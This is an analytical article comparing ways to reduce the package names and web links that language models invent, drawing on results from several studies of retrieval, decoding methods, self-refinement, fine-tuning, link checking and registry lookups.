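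Only 1 of the 1,547 answers to solvable requests was a refusal. This is encouraging, because refusals would be a poor solution if models also refused reasonable requests. The result may not hold for new software, since a model cannot distinguish a package published after its training from one that never existed. If the solvable requests mostly named established packages, the result doesn't show whether models that refuse fictional packages would also refuse real ones published last month.

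## What lowers the rate where temperature does not?

Giving a model the missing names, or checking its names against an outside source, usually lowers the invention rate more than lowering the temperature does. This fits the explanation that missing knowledge is the main cause, since changing the temperature only shifts probability among names the model can already produce.

Djire and colleagues made the most direct comparison, giving eight small models the same requests under each remedy. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own list of packages up to five times. In retrieval, software looks up registry entries and adds them to the prompt. The table gives the average share of packages that did not exist:

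| Prompts | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| All four languages | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| All four, with false names in the prompt | 73.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

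Retrieval had by far the lowest average rate, even though it raised the rate for JavaScript by 12.7 points. When the prompts contained false names, greedy decoding did not lower the rate, but retrieval and self-refinement each lowered it by about 14 points.

### How retrieval works, and how it fails

Spracklen and colleagues roughly halved CodeLlama 7B's rate of invented packages, and cut DeepSeek 6.7B's by a quarter, by adding information about real packages to the prompt. They had Llama 2 write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages could help answer, which gave them 65,000 statements linking a package to a topic. For each task, retrieval software added the five statements closest in meaning to the request, so the model could copy a real name instead of composing one.

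Retrieval also preserves more real packages than greedy decoding does. The counts published by Djire and colleagues imply that retrieval removed 65% of the invented Python names and 12% of the real ones, compared with 53% and 36% for greedy decoding. In Ruby, invented names fell from about 26,400 to 7,200, while real ones rose from 42,700 to 54,100.

These tests probably overstate how much retrieval helps. Djire and colleagues wrote their prompts from the descriptions of popular packages, then searched the registry for matches, so the search may often have found the same package the prompt was based on. A request for a package from Tarnwell, a fictional company, would be harder. Retrieval could give the model the correct name, `python-tarnwell-sdk`, if the collection included it. But a collection of popular packages would probably leave it out, and the model might still invent `tarnwell-client`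 after reading about five packages for other devices.

The JavaScript result seems to come from a technical fault. With retrieval, Gemma 1B's rate fell from 53.9% to 3.5% in Ruby but rose from 33.7% to 60.9% in JavaScript, and six of the other seven models also got worse in JavaScript. A model that can copy Ruby names can presumably copy JavaScript names too. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm index or the search settings but do not identify the fault. Retrieval is not inherently harmful in JavaScript, since it lowered the rate of all eight models when the prompts contained false names.

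The two studies that tested retrieval in Rust got different results. Djire and colleagues found that it lowered the rate by an average of 24.9 points. Zheng and colleagues, who searched the 10,000 most downloaded crates, found that it lowered the rate by 1.9 and 1.0 points in two models and raised it by 0.3 in a third. It seems likely that many of the inventions they counted are ordinary code, which supplying crate names could not remove.

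### Borrowing tokens from a larger model

Djire and colleagues also tested methods that change how a model picks tokens without looking anything up. Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a stronger model assigns more probability than a weaker one does, had an average rate of 29.8%. DoLa, which compares the predictions of early and late layers within one model, averaged 38.0%, and ALCD, a variant that makes that comparison only at selected tokens, averaged 33.8%. None of these methods improved on ordinary sampling.

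The fourth method, nudging, takes the next token from the largest model in the same family whenever the original model has low confidence in its own. This made the two DeepSeek models much worse, but the other six averaged 17.1%, about the same as with retrieval (17.3%). That result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model needs outside facts.

Part of the gain may come from the larger model's better memory for names, and part probably comes from shorter lists. Across all eight models, the number of Python names fell from 79,965 under ordinary sampling to 17,628 under nudging, and the number of real packages fell from about 60,200 to 13,900.

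### Why a model can recognise its own invention

Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each name was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek 6.7B correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own answers. CodeLlama 7B did worse because it classified most names as valid.

A model can write a name that it can recognise as false, because writing a name and judging one are different tasks. After `import`, the model has to write some name, and it may choose the most likely one even if that is a poor guess. Asking whether `rivergauge_tools` exists gives the model the whole name, which its internal signals for unfamiliar names can then respond to, and lets it answer "no".

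The models judged package names from other models about as well as their own. For GPT-4 Turbo, precision and recall were both 0.89 on its own names and 0.91 on names from other models. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that models implicitly understand their own error patterns, but the ability looks more like general familiarity with real packages.

A similar check works for publications, where asking about a detail such as authorship may expose an invented title that the model repeats every time. According to Rao and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that models accurately recall who wrote real references but give inconsistent authors for invented ones.

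When inventions are rare, even an accurate check can flag more real packages than invented ones. Suppose a model invents 36 of every 1,000 packages, about GPT-4 Turbo's rate, and correctly classifies 89% of both real and invented names. It would flag 32 invented packages and 106 real ones. Removing every flagged name would lower the invention rate from 3.6% to 0.5%, but it would also remove 11% of the real packages.

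### Mixed results from self-refinement

Self-refinement has helped less than these detection scores suggest. Djire and colleagues found that it lowered the rate in 20 of 32 combinations of model and language and raised it in 12. Llama 8B's average fell from 30.6% to 16.4%, while Qwen 3B's rose from 26.3% to 28.0% and DeepSeek 6.7B's from 23.0% to 27.6%. Spracklen and colleagues, however, had found an improvement in a DeepSeek model of the same size. The starting rates for Llama 8B and DeepSeek 6.7B are doubtful because they exactly match the greedy-decoding rates.

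When the models wrote whole programs instead of lists, self-refinement increased the number of both real and invented packages. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes a different defence, notes that self-refinement often misses invented packages that the model generates with high confidence. These names are also the most likely to reappear on every run.

Zheng and colleagues found that the rate fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points in all three Rust models they tested. Some of this may be a change in style, because their prompt told the models to write standard-library paths in full, as in `std::thread::spawn`, which keeps the extraction method from counting `thread` as an invented crate.

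### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples, produced the largest reduction for packages. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two models on 560,000 answers from their main experiment, after removing the invented names. They then compared the remedies:

| Share of invented packages | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.1% | 26.3% |
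| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The retrained models produced more reliable package names but wrote worse code. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, DeepSeek's share of correct solutions fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%.

It is also unclear whether the models memorised more real names or learned to stick to well-known packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that named fewer distinct packages generally had lower invention rates. If the test reused prompts from the training examples, the models could also have remembered some of the answers.

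*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) proposes using a small set of examples to change only a limited part of the model. This might damage the model's other abilities less than a broader change would.

### Invented links despite web search

Models that search the web still appear to invent addresses, although this form of retrieval should make inventing them unnecessary. Rao and colleagues found probable inventions from all ten systems they examined in April 2026. The systems, eight models with web search and two deep research agents, had answered up to 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

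| System | Links | Failed to open | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
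| GPT-4o, search version | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

All of these systems are out of date. The links in the table add up to 23,269, but the paper's abstract gives 53,090, which apparently includes systems left out of the analysis.

The two agents together invented 10.7% of their links, and the eight search models invented 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search models' average, so these figures don't show that agents in general invent more. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of the addresses it has read into a new one, much as a model composes a package name. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not check how either agent works.

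Gaps in the web archive may have inflated these rates, perhaps especially for Chinese pages.

Rao and colleagues also checked 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across 32 fields. The share that failed to open ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The links came from the search tools' own lists of sources, not from text the models had written, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models invent links. The failed links more likely pointed to pages that had disappeared since the search engine last visited them.

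### Letting a model check its links

Rao and colleagues then gave those three models their link-checking tool, urlhealth, and had them answer 435 questions. The tool requests an address and looks for an archived copy if the server reports that the page does not exist. The model can then replace a link that fails.

| Model | Failed before | Failed after | Reported reduction | Dead or probably invented, from the paper's detailed results |
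|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4-fold | 0.5% |

The last column should match the "after" column but doesn't. For GPT-5.1, the 0.6% covers only dead pages that once existed and leaves out another 1.8% that were probably invented. Based on the last column, the reductions are roughly seven- to tenfold, and GPT-5.1 does not get below 1%, contrary to the abstract's claim.

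The improvement may also come partly from a change in which links were counted. GPT-5.1 had 46.4 links per question in the earlier test and 11.1 with urlhealth. If the earlier figure covers every link the search returned and the urlhealth figure covers only the links the model cited, some of the failing links would have dropped out without any checking.

A model also has to act on what the tool reports. In an early trial with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still failed. The model kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had flagged, and 48 invented links survived, some through as many as 14 rounds of correction. Software that deletes flagged links would work even when the model fails to correct them. Rao and colleagues also propose allowing systems to cite only pages they have actually visited.

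Neither approach establishes that a page supports the claim, because a working link can still lead to an irrelevant page.

### Why a registered package may still be the wrong one

The package equivalent of a link check is a registry lookup, which catches any name that nobody has registered. Raj and Sahu describe it as the cheapest defence. It seldom rejects a name because the registry has removed the package. Of the 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined, only 133 (0.17%) had belonged to packages that PyPI later removed.

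*PackMonitor* is meant to eliminate invented package names by monitoring the model's output during generation. In principle, software can do this by blocking any token that cannot lead to a registered name. But if it blocks `tarnwell-client` and the model hasn't learned the right package, the model may output the name of an unrelated package that exists. The user would then still have the wrong package, even with an invention rate of zero.

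The lookup also fails once an attacker registers an invented name, because the name then passes as real. A list of trusted, popular packages would be safer, but Spracklen and colleagues call it a blunt approach that needs constant updating. It would also reject many new and obscure packages, which models are least likely to have learned about.

Replacing an invented package name with the nearest registered one is risky because the nearest real package would often have nothing to do with the task. Zheng and colleagues suggest this correction for Rust, where most of the names they counted were close to a real crate's. But in the Python data of Spracklen and colleagues, only 13.4% of the invented names were within two single-character edits of a real name, and 48.6% were at least six edits away.

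More information about a package can help show whether it is safe. Raj and Sahu describe classifiers that use the number of maintainers, the download rank and the similarity of the name to known packages. They first trained a separate classifier for each language model, then found that a single one worked well enough for all. The registration date is another clue. If someone registered a package after the model's training data ends, the model cannot have learned of it in training. Unless the model found the name through retrieval, a match between its suggestion and the package may be a coincidence or a trap.

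For Rust, Zheng and colleagues recommend checking the code against `Cargo.toml`, the file where a programmer must list a crate before the build will download it. An invented crate that appears only in the code normally causes a build error. If someone fixes the error by adding the invented name to the file, a malicious crate registered under that name can run its own code during the build.
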